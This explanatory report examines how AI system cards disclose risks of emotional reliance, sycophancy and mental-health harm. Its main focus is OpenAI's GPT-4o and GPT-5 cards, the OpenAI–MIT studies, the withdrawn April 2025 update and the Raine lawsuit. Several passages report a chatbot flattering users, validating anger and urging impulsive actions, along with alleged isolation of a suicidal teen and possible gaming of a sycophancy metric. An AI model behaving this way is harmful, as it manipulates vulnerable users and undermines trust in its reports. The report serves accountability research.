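# What AI system cards reveal and omit about emotional reliance and other societal risks

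## What a system card is and what emotional reliance means

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes about a new model, usually on the day the model comes out. The developer describes what the model can do, which dangers it tested for and how, and what protections it added. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish system cards. Google, Meta and xAI publish comparable documents, and some developers keep the older name "model card".

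Much of a modern card covers catastrophic capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Since 2024 some cards have also covered emotional reliance, which means unhealthy emotional dependence on an AI system or attachment to it, especially where it displaces other people or other parts of life. OpenAI named the risk in its August 2024 card for GPT-4o but gave no figures, and first published test scores for it in October 2025. Emotional reliance is one of several psychosocial risks, which are possible harms to users' mental health, relationships or judgement, usually gradual and spread over many people. People outside the company cannot see its internal tests or its users' conversations, so they depend heavily on the card to learn how large the developer thinks the problem is and whether a new model makes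 it better or worse.

### The system card

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, defines system cards as descriptions of "the properties and risk profile of AI systems". Strictly speaking, a model is the trained network alone, while a system is the product around it, including the filters, usage rules and monitoring that affect what a user experiences. Developers use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely, and the contents of the two overlap.

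The form began with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that a record of one to two pages accompany every released model. Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, gave two worked examples, a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. The record had nine sections, running from the model's basic details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats. Its central feature was separate test results for different groups of people, because researchers had discovered that commercial face-recognition systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women only after the systems were in use. Two of the proposals bear on emotional reliance. Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to choose metrics that reflect a model's likely effects in the real world, and they included the people a model affects among the card's readers,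 since those people might use it to pursue remedies.

In February 2022, Meta, the owner of Instagram, extended cards from models to systems. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed an overview of a system's parts and how they interact, and Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented a pilot card for how Instagram ranks posts in its feed. Meta pointed out that the same image classifier might flag harmful posts in one product and help recommend posts in another, so a card about the classifier alone leaves out much of how these products affect people. Meta also warned that no card is definitive, since the system keeps changing after the card is published.

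OpenAI took up the idea in April 2022 with a document on its image generator DALL·E 2. The document, excerpted in the AI Incident Database, summarised early findings on risks and mitigations while the product was still in preview. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* followed in March 2023 and credited the earlier forms. More than 50 outside experts tested that model, and OpenAI explored twelve kinds of risk, including false statements, weapons, privacy and economic effects, but not emotional attachment.

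OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) is an early example of a card that reports both how often something happened and what the company did about it. In a trial covering more than 100,000 requests from real users, OpenAI found public figures in fewer than 2.6% of the images. It then added refusals, a longer blocklist and a filter that removes such images after generation.

Cards have since grown very long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. It covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's possible welfare, and general capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and also considered outside evaluators' findings when deciding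 on the launch.

Disclosure varies a good deal, however. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) surveyed 100 model cards and found that more than 90% included the technical categories of information, but fewer than half included many of the safety-critical ones.

Developers run many of the tests in a card to apply a separate document, the safety framework. This is a published policy that names the severe risks a developer tracks and commits it to specific responses when test results show that a model has reached a given level of ability, called a capability threshold. Anthropic has one threshold for a model that could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and a higher one for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model had crossed the lower threshold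 but not the higher one, and it released the general version with biological safeguards. In the same week OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's own framework, and listed the protections the company had strengthened as a result.

### Emotional reliance and its neighbours

The most specific definition in use comes from OpenAI. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) distinguishes healthy engagement from worrying patterns of use, such as when a user seems attached only to the model and their relationships, well-being or duties suffer as a result. This definition requires both attachment and harm. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, describes research in which people confide in chatbots and credit them with empathy and care. Under OpenAI's definition,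 a user could do all of that and still count as healthy if the rest of their life didn't suffer. Deciding when harm begins requires judgement, and the shorter wording in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT", doesn't specify what counts as unhealthy.

An invented user, Marta, can help to distinguish emotional reliance from heavy use, overreliance and sycophancy. She is a freelance translator who keeps ChatGPT open seven hours a day to check terminology, but she would switch to a cheaper competitor tomorrow. One day the model supplies a wrong legal term, she does not check it, and her client complains. In its GPT-4 system card, OpenAI used the term overreliance for cases like this, where users trust the model too much and miss its mistakes. That evening Marta complains to the model about her sister, and it agrees with every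 word. This is sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Unlike reliance, which is a condition of the user, sycophancy is a property of the model's behaviour.

None of this is emotional reliance yet. Suppose that over the winter Marta gives up most of her translation work and talks to ChatGPT for only forty minutes a night. It becomes the one conversation she looks forward to. She stops returning her sister's calls and turns down dinners to be home for it. She is now emotionally reliant, even though her hours of use have fallen by nine-tenths.

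Acute crises are a separate risk because the danger is immediate and a single reply may matter a great deal, as when Marta writes one night that she intends to kill herself or that her neighbours are putting thoughts into her head. OpenAI tests separately for suicide and self-harm, for psychosis and mania, and for emotional reliance, but notes that some users show signs of more than one. These problems can worsen each other. A flattering model gives Marta a reason to come back, and once she has withdrawn from her sister, there is nobody to notice a crisis. But someone with no attachment to a chatbot may also send it a suicidal message.

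MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day tended to report more emotional dependence and more loneliness, so hours of use are some evidence of both. But loneliness and dependence don't always rise together. eWeek's *Feeling Addicted to ChatGPT?*, a summary of the same research, reports that personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence, and non-personal conversations with more dependence. If that pattern holds, a monitor that searches for affectionate messages will miss some dependent users.

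### What a developer can measure

A developer could collect evidence on four things in cases like Marta's: how the model responds in a test, how often the pattern occurs in real use, what happens to users over time, and what the model caused. A good result on one implies little about the others.

Tests cost the least, and a developer can run them before release. Staff assemble conversations, let the model write a reply, and have a grader, often another AI model, mark whether the reply stays within the developer's policy. The share that passes is the safe-response rate. OpenAI built its test for emotional reliance as a challenge set, a collection of conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that error rates on it do not represent average traffic. A score of 95% therefore does not mean that the model will break policy on one in twenty of Marta's evenings. Developers can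 use the score to compare two models on the same hard cases and to detect a regression, which is a worse score than the previous model's.

The value of such a test depends on the policy behind it, and experts differ on what a good reply looks like. Clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the company's test conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from past models. Because the tested model starts from a conversation that has already gone wrong, the result shows little about whether it would have led Marta there itself. A simulated-user test, in which another model plays the user over many turns, partly addresses this, but it involves no human and so cannot show whether Marta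 calls her sister.

Prevalence is the share of users, conversations or messages in which something occurs, and it has to be measured in real traffic. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. Both figures describe the same product, but the first is five times the second because it is a share of users rather than messages. A reader who sees only one of them could easily misjudge how common such attachment is.

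Rare patterns are also hard to count. OpenAI compares the task to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In a hypothetical group of a million users, 1,500 (0.15%) are reliant, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 1,350 reliant users and 9,985 others, or 1.13% of all users, which is more than seven times the true rate. If engineers then cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, the detector flags about 0.23% of users. A developer could report that as a fall of about four-fifths in reliance, even though the number of reliant users hadn't changed. Developers can correct for such errors, but outsiders can check the correction only if the developer publishes the detector's error rates.

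Tests and live traffic can also give opposite results. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the emotional reliance test but better in early measurements on live users. Both results can be true because the test covers near-worst cases, while the live measurements cover typical use.

Traffic alone cannot show whether users grow lonelier, so researchers have to ask them more than once. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab took a step in this direction by combining an analysis of ChatGPT use with surveys of users. Surveys can measure outcomes that chat logs do not record. But if a survey finds that heavy users are lonely, that does not show whether the chatbot isolated them or lonely people sought it out.

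Researchers can settle the direction of cause and effect by assigning people at random. In a second study, which it registered in advance, the MIT Media Lab had nearly 1,000 participants use ChatGPT for four weeks. It tested how features such as the model's personality, or the choice between text and voice, affect loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so a later difference between them is probably due to the feature. But the study compared only versions of ChatGPT, so it can't show how any of them affects people relative to using no chatbot. Four weeks may also be too short for a habit that took Marta a winter to form. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of heightened attachment in a given week, which would be one or two people in a random thousand. A trial of this size can therefore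 detect shifts in the average user but reveals very little about serious cases.

### Why gradual harm is hard to attribute

When a model helps someone carry out a major attack, investigators have a single case to examine, with a date and a place. They may be able to recover the conversations, and can ask whether the attacker would have managed without them, though that question can be difficult too.

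Marta's case offers nothing comparable. No single message did the damage, and each might pass a safety test. Writing about risks of self-harm and violence that become clear only over time, OpenAI noted that the signals can be subtle, scattered across messages or buried in ordinary conversation. There are always other possible explanations too. Marta was losing work, and she and her sister had quarrelled before. She also would not have been talking to the same model throughout. OpenAI published emotional reliance results for three successive versions of its instant chat model between August and November 2025. Each card describes one version, but a user's habit carries over to the next. *Frontier AI Auditing* has a category for harms of this sort, "emergent social phenomena", which are spread across society yet connected to the deployment of particular AI systems, though that connection is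 hard to establish.

Suppose one adult in ten loses touch with a close friend in a given year, and that using a chatbot raises the figure to 10.5%. Among 100 million users, that makes half a million additional lost friendships, on top of the ten million that would have ended anyway. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a trial would need about 58,000 people in each of two groups to detect the difference. Even a successful trial would show only that the chatbot caused about one in 21 of the users' lost friendships, not whether it caused the loss of Marta's.

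## 2023 to March 2025: emotional reliance is named, then studied in users

### Overreliance in the GPT-4 card

In its GPT-4 card of March 2023, OpenAI treated dependence on a chatbot mainly as overreliance, or misplaced trust in its answers. It noted that people may ask about fields they don't know well enough to spot an error. It warned that users who grow comfortable with the system may fail to learn new skills or may lose important ones, and expected the risk to grow as models became more capable and more widely used.

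Making the model more accurate does not remove the risk of overreliance. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false claims about the world. But people who find a model right about subjects they know tend to trust it on subjects they don't, so OpenAI thought the remaining errors could become more dangerous. Some of OpenAI's early studies suggested that even the model's hedging might encourage overreliance, because users came to trust its caution. OpenAI published figures for the model's errors but not for users' trust, which overreliance also depends on.

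The GPT-4 system card came closest to discussing emotional attachment in its advice to companies building products on the model. To prevent dependency, OpenAI urged them not to imply that the model is human and to consider how changes to its style, tone or "perceived personality" might affect users.

### The GPT-4o card names the risk

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, as Tom's Guide reported in *GPT-4o voice is so good it could make users ‘emotionally attached’*, and published its system card on 8 August. By then the text version was in use, but only a limited group had access to Advanced Voice Mode, in which the model processes and produces speech directly instead of converting it to text and back. The model could answer speech in about a third of a second, roughly as fast as a person in conversation.

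OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) has a short section on emotional reliance and "anthropomorphization", which means attributing human qualities to things that aren't human. Its evidence came from OpenAI's early internal trials and from more than 100 outside testers, known as red teamers, who tried successive versions of the model between March and June 2024 and examined anthropomorphism among other risks. In the last phase, 65 of the red teamers spoke live with the model through the iPhone app. During the trials and red teaming, OpenAI noticed people using language that might indicate a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), reported that the outside testers also thanked the chatbot more often in voice mode and told it "I'll miss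 you" when testing ended.

These remarks are weak evidence for or against emotional reliance. A tester who says goodbye to a chatbot on the last day of a project may be joking or just being polite. OpenAI considered the examples benign but thought they showed a need for longer-term research. It didn't report how many testers spoke this way.

OpenAI then wrote that users might form social relationships with the model and feel less need for other people, which could help lonely people but could also harm healthy relationships. It added that long use might affect manners, because the model lets users interrupt and "take the mic" at any time, and they might start doing the same to other people.

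OpenAI expected some product features to strengthen these effects. A lifelike voice could lead users to trust false statements more than they should. According to OpenAI, a model that completes tasks for users and remembers details about them offers "a compelling product experience" but also creates the potential for "over-reliance and dependence". OpenAI therefore could not remove the source of the risk without making the product less attractive.

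The card gave no metric, rate or threshold for emotional reliance. Its table of six risks and OpenAI's measures against them includes imitating a user's voice and identifying a speaker from a recording, but not emotional reliance. OpenAI reported that correct refusals to identify speakers had risen from 83% in an early version to 98% in the deployed one. On emotional reliance, it made a follow-up commitment, a published promise to measure or report something after release. It said it intended "to further study the potential for emotional reliance" and how combining voice with other features might drive behaviour. It set no date for this work and did not say what finding would lead it to change the product.

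### The persuasion study in the same card

OpenAI did measure another psychological effect, persuasion, for the same card. Persuasion was then one of four risks in its safety framework, though the company later removed it. For text, OpenAI compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers on political topics. The model was no more persuasive than the human writing overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, which put it just inside the "medium" risk level.

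For voice, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a competitive Senate race. Participants either listened to a recorded clip of the model or a human, or held a conversation with one of them. OpenAI measured how far their party preferences shifted, then asked again a week later. OpenAI's web version of the card includes the effect sizes. Conversations with the model moved opinion by 5.74%, compared with 8.85% for conversations with a person, and the model's clips moved it by 6.08%, compared with 7.82% for human clips. A week later, the effects were 0.82% for the model's conversations and −0.72% for its clips, compared with 1.78% and 1.19% for the human versions. After the second survey, OpenAI played participants clips arguing the opposite side to limit any lasting influence.

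This design gave readers information that the section on emotional reliance lacked. The human comparison groups showed whether the model was unusually persuasive, and the second survey showed that most of the effect was short-lived. OpenAI had registered its thresholds in advance, so it could not choose them to suit the results. The framework also contained a release rule, which is a condition set before testing for holding back or changing a release. If a model scored "high" on persuasion or any of the other three risks, OpenAI would not deploy it until safeguards had lowered the score to "medium".

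Emotional reliance is harder to study than political persuasion because an attachment may take months to form, whereas a political message can work within minutes. OpenAI could hardly run a study lasting months on every new model, but the outside testing of GPT-4o lasted nearly four months, long enough for a four-week trial. Researchers also had suitable questionnaires, since three of the four that OpenAI and MIT later used dated from 2022 or earlier. Even without a trial, OpenAI could have published a plan stating what outcome it would measure, what size of effect would concern it and when it would report.

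### The study of ChatGPT conversations

The promised research appeared on 21 March 2025, seven months after the card. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which OpenAI wrote with the MIT Media Lab, announced two studies of "affective use", meaning use for emotional purposes such as seeking support or managing a mood. One examined ordinary users' behaviour, and the other was a randomised trial.

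*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first study in full and summarises the second. The four OpenAI researchers on the project had all contributed to the GPT-4o card, and they used its red-teaming data to build their main instrument, a set of 25 automated classifiers. Each classifier is a question that a language model answers about a conversation, such as whether the user prefers the chatbot to people for emotional discussions, or whether the chatbot calls the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers first check for themes such as loneliness or dependence, and the 20 narrower ones run only if a related broad one is positive. The researchers applied them to more than 3 million conversations without any person reading the text.

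The researchers compared two groups of people who used Advanced Voice Mode. The "power users" had each been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day, and the control group was a random sample of voice users. In mid-November 2024, 4,076 people from the two groups answered a short survey that included questions about whether they considered ChatGPT a friend and whether they would be upset if its "personality" changed.

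Power users triggered every classifier more often than the control group, in some cases more than twice as often, but they also varied widely among themselves. Phang and colleagues examined about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. Most triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all, while a small number triggered them in more than half. An average across all users would hide this small group almost entirely, so a developer that reports only averages could miss a serious problem.

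The classifier results also partly matched what users said about themselves. Among roughly 400 people with both survey answers and enough English conversations, those who called ChatGPT a friend sought support from it or expressed affection for it more often than the others did. This is evidence that conversation logs contain some information about attachment. It doesn't show that the attached users were worse off, because the survey did not measure loneliness or contact with other people. One question asked whether ChatGPT had changed users' desire to interact with others, but the answers are users' own guesses about cause and effect.

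Phang and colleagues followed power users for up to three months. Among those active on at least 14 days, emotional signs mostly stayed level or declined, but they increased for a minority. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in these people's lives caused the increase. They began following each person only after a day of very heavy use, so they did not see how the habit started. Someone like Marta, the invented translator, would not have entered the power-user group if she typed to ChatGPT instead of speaking, however attached she became.

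The survey also has a selection problem because it appeared as an optional pop-up on the ChatGPT website. It missed people who ignored pop-ups or used only the phone app, even though voice mode was at first available only on phones. These choices affect OpenAI's headline conclusion that emotional engagement is rare in real use. The vast majority of the conversations it examined contained no emotional signs, but the main sample was made up of voice users, many chosen for heavy use, and an affectionate message is not the same as emotional reliance. The study therefore gave no estimate of how many ChatGPT users were emotionally reliant.

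### The four-week trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked participants to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person one of three versions: text, a voice instructed to be "formal, composed, and efficient", or a voice instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating". They also randomly assigned each person to talk each day about a set personal topic, a set impersonal topic, or whatever they liked. That made nine groups of about 109 people.

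The researchers measured four outcomes with questionnaires. The table below gives the average initial score for each outcome and the coefficient for daily use. The coefficient shows how the final score varied with time spent on the chatbot, after adjusting for initial score, age, gender and assigned group.

| Outcome | Scale | Average at first measurement | Coefficient for daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
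| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 2.22 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | 3.23 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | 1.45 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | 1.20 | +0.04 |

People who spent more time with the chatbot therefore ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than others who had started with the same scores. All four associations were statistically significant. But Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the version and the task, not the number of minutes, so this part of the study, like any survey of heavy users, can't show that heavier use caused these differences. Participants who began with less social contact used the chatbot slightly more. Adjusting for starting scores accounts for that, but not for anything that happened during the month. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have seen fewer friends and talked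 to ChatGPT more, without either change causing the other.

The association was also modest. Phang and colleagues calculated a correlation of −0.217 between time spent and the change in socialising, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation between participants.

Random assignment helped with the question OpenAI had raised in 2024, whether voice increases the risk. In a preliminary sample of nearly 400,000 real conversations, most classifiers had given positive results three to ten times as often for voice as for text. In the trial, however, people with a voice version were less dependent than people who spent the same amount of time on the text version, by 0.07 points on the five-point scale for the formal voice and 0.11 for the lively one. Both voice groups were also slightly less lonely than the text group. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want emotional contact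 choose voice mode in ordinary life, which would explain why real voice conversations contain more of it.

Participants with the lively voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, against 4.35 for text. If a voice leads people to talk for longer, and longer use does harm, then the comparison at equal time leaves out part of the voice's effect. A company deciding whether to launch a voice mode needs to know the total effect, including the effect of any extra use. The apparent benefits of voice faded among heavier users, and heavy users of the formal voice socialised less and had more problematic use than comparable text users.

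The topic of conversation also made a small difference. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those given personal topics finished 0.03 points lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but 0.06 points less dependent. Among heavier users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and practical problems, and call for research on this. If they are right, the line between overreliance and emotional reliance is less clear than the two cards imply.

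The trial's largest gap is that it had no group without a chatbot. Across all groups, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this.

The trial had other limits. Researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, so they missed any earlier change. They recruited 2,539 people but only 981 completed the study, and those who left may have responded differently to the chatbot. The participants were English-speaking adults in the United States, and they reported all four outcomes themselves. The starting score for dependence was close to the lowest possible, so the trial mostly compared small differences among people with little attachment. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, well below the 40 minutes Marta spends each night.

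### How far the research kept the promise of 2024

OpenAI studied emotional reliance further, as it had promised. It had also called for both internal and independent academic research. The trial was academic but not fully independent, since four of its authors worked at OpenAI and it studied OpenAI's own product. OpenAI analyzed the real conversations itself, using data that outsiders could not examine. Still, the researchers published unflattering results about heavy use, along with the instructions for their classifiers so that others could use them.

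The research covered voice much better than the other features that had concerned OpenAI in 2024. Memory was switched on during the trial, but the researchers did not vary it, so they could not isolate its effect. They later said they would examine personalisation if they ran the study again. Among power users, they did compare people who had written their own instructions for ChatGPT with people who hadn't, and found no meaningful difference in emotional signs. The 2024 card had also called for more diverse users, but the trial covered only English speakers in one country.

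The studies did not lead to a threshold or a release rule. In the joint announcement, OpenAI said it would update its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, but it did not commit to repeating the measurements for new models. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, published on 27 February 2025, three weeks before the studies, reported that conversations with the new model felt "more natural" and credited it with "improved emotional intelligence". The card presented these as advantages and reported no significant increase in safety risk, although OpenAI's 2024 card had linked more human-like interaction to emotional reliance.

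Developers could have adapted some of the researchers' measures for later cards. Fang and colleagues, for instance, used automated classifiers to check how often each version ignored a user's boundaries, such as signs of discomfort or a need for space. The lively voice did so in about 14% of its messages, and the text version in 3%. This kind of test needs conversations but not a month of questionnaires, so a developer could repeat it for each new model. The emotional reliance scores OpenAI began publishing in October 2025 instead measure how often a model responds safely. They do not measure any of the trial's four outcomes, so they cannot show whether a new model leaves users lonelier or more dependent than the last one.

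## April to October 2025: a withdrawn update and the first published scores

### The sycophantic update

A month after OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published their studies, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. On Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

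In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account that followed on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company listed emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns such behaviour can raise.

OpenAI traced the change to training. In one stage, reward signals score the model's replies, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

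Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills and chat behaviour, asked experienced staff to talk to it, ran safety tests, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares users of the new version with users of the old one. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some staff testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later admitted that "this was the wrong call".

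User approval is poor evidence about sycophancy because people tend to like being flattered. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* describes a Stanford University experiment in which more than 1,000 volunteers discussed real and hypothetical situations with chatbots, some of them modified to be less agreeable. Volunteers who received sycophantic replies felt more justified in their behaviour and were less willing to make up after an argument. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its replies more highly, so the sycophantic version would win an A/B test that records only ratings.

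OpenAI's safety tests checked answers to questions about suicide and health, but the tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users trying to cause direct harm. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec had a whole section against sycophancy. OpenAI also acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the release process.

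OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality, reliability and similar matters as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Outsiders can check whether the company announces its updates, but not how much weight it gives to testers' concerns. OpenAI set no score or other condition that would automatically stop a release.

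The episode also showed that system cards can become outdated as a model is updated. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but it reserved system cards for "big new launches". It did not proactively announce the April update because it had expected the changes to be subtle. Readers would have learned little about how ChatGPT behaved that week from the system card OpenAI had published eight months earlier.

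### What the GPT-5 card measured and deferred

OpenAI published sycophancy scores with its next major model. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released on 7 August, reports how the models handled a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and might draw out a sycophantic reply. Lower scores are better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the slower "thinking" version scored 0.040.

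OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests on real traffic. It was 69% less prevalent among free users and 75% less prevalent among paying users with the fast version of GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o. The offline score had fallen by a similar amount, 64%, and the agreement between the two methods makes the improvement more credible than either result would alone.

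OpenAI gave only the relative fall in prevalence, so a 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of replies to 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5, and it did not say whether the same scoring method produced the published results. If it did, the model may partly have learned to produce replies that score well on that method, and an independent scorer might find a smaller improvement.

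The card contained no results for emotional dependency or other mental or emotional distress. OpenAI said these were hard to measure, partly because they appeared to be rare. It was consulting clinicians and researchers who study how people interact with computers, and it expected "to share more about this work soon". This was a firmer commitment to follow up than the one in the GPT-4o card because OpenAI now described the kind of benchmark it intended to share, though it still gave no date.

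When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Many users protested online, and some described the change as losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The Washington Post column *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem* argued that GPT-5's more robotic tone would not be enough unless the chatbot also reminded users that it was a bot.

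The protest can't be used to estimate how many people were emotionally reliant, because people who complain online are not a random sample of users, and some preferred GPT-4o's writing or had built their work around it. But it drew attention to the distress a company may cause by removing a model people have become attached to, which tests of the model's replies can't detect. Before removing GPT-4o, OpenAI had published no estimate of how many people were attached to it.

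### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. On 26 August, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the suit as the first of its kind against OpenAI. Another family had brought a similar case against the chatbot company Character.AI the previous autumn, and the judge had allowed most of its claims to proceed.

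The Raines allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated Adam from his family as he confided in it. According to Fortune (2025), they also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but didn't end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. Platformer reported that in October they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had shortened safety testing and had instructed the model to continue conversations about self-harm rather than end them or change the subject. Adam died two weeks before the April update, so his parents' claims concern an earlier version of GPT-4o than the one OpenAI withdrew.

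*Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025), published on the day of the suit, acknowledged that the company's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew. For example, the model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that broke the rules many messages later. OpenAI also wrote that it did not aim to hold people's attention or measure success by time spent. Its May account had listed "usage patterns" among the data it collected in A/B tests, but did not explain whether more use counted in an update's favour.

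OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 court answer, it argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). These arguments don't settle the matter, because a chatbot can still harm a person who was already at risk, and a model that often recommends help may also discourage someone from seeking it. A court will have to judge the conversations as a whole.

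Judge Stephen Murphy joined the Raine case with 11 other suits in the Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported the move, and the Raines opposed it. The families who asked for coordination alleged that features including memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy and constant availability fostered psychological dependency. OpenAI's 2024 card had already linked memory and human-like interaction to reliance. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

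The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that it is a product with a defective design.

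Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. They also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that it worked to build dependency. The lawsuits could reveal more than any system card has, because the families' lawyers expect to obtain terabytes of data through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant material.

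### How OpenAI produced the October scores

On 27 October 2025, 81 days after the GPT-5 card, OpenAI published its first test scores for emotional reliance in an addendum to that card. The addendum compares the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with an update that OpenAI had deployed on 3 October, so users had been talking to the new version for more than three weeks before outsiders could see its scores.

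OpenAI began with its challenge set of conversations that existing models had handled badly. The set contained "more than 1,000", according to OpenAI's accompanying post. Each model then wrote replies to these conversations. OpenAI ran the August model on the set retrospectively, because the test had not existed when that model came out.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations, and asked outside mental health experts to review its definitions. A language model then graded each reply by checking whether it contained anything that the relevant policy disallows. The addendum labels the safe-response rate "not_unsafe". A rate of 0.976 means that the grader found no violation in 97.6% of replies.

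The table below gives the rates for emotional reliance and three related tests from OpenAI's addendum, with failures converted to a number per 1,000 replies.

| Test | August model | October model | Failures per 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | 493, then 24 |
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 0.273 | 0.926 | 727, then 74 |
| Self-harm: intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | 126, then 67 |
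| Self-harm: instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | 195, then 110 |

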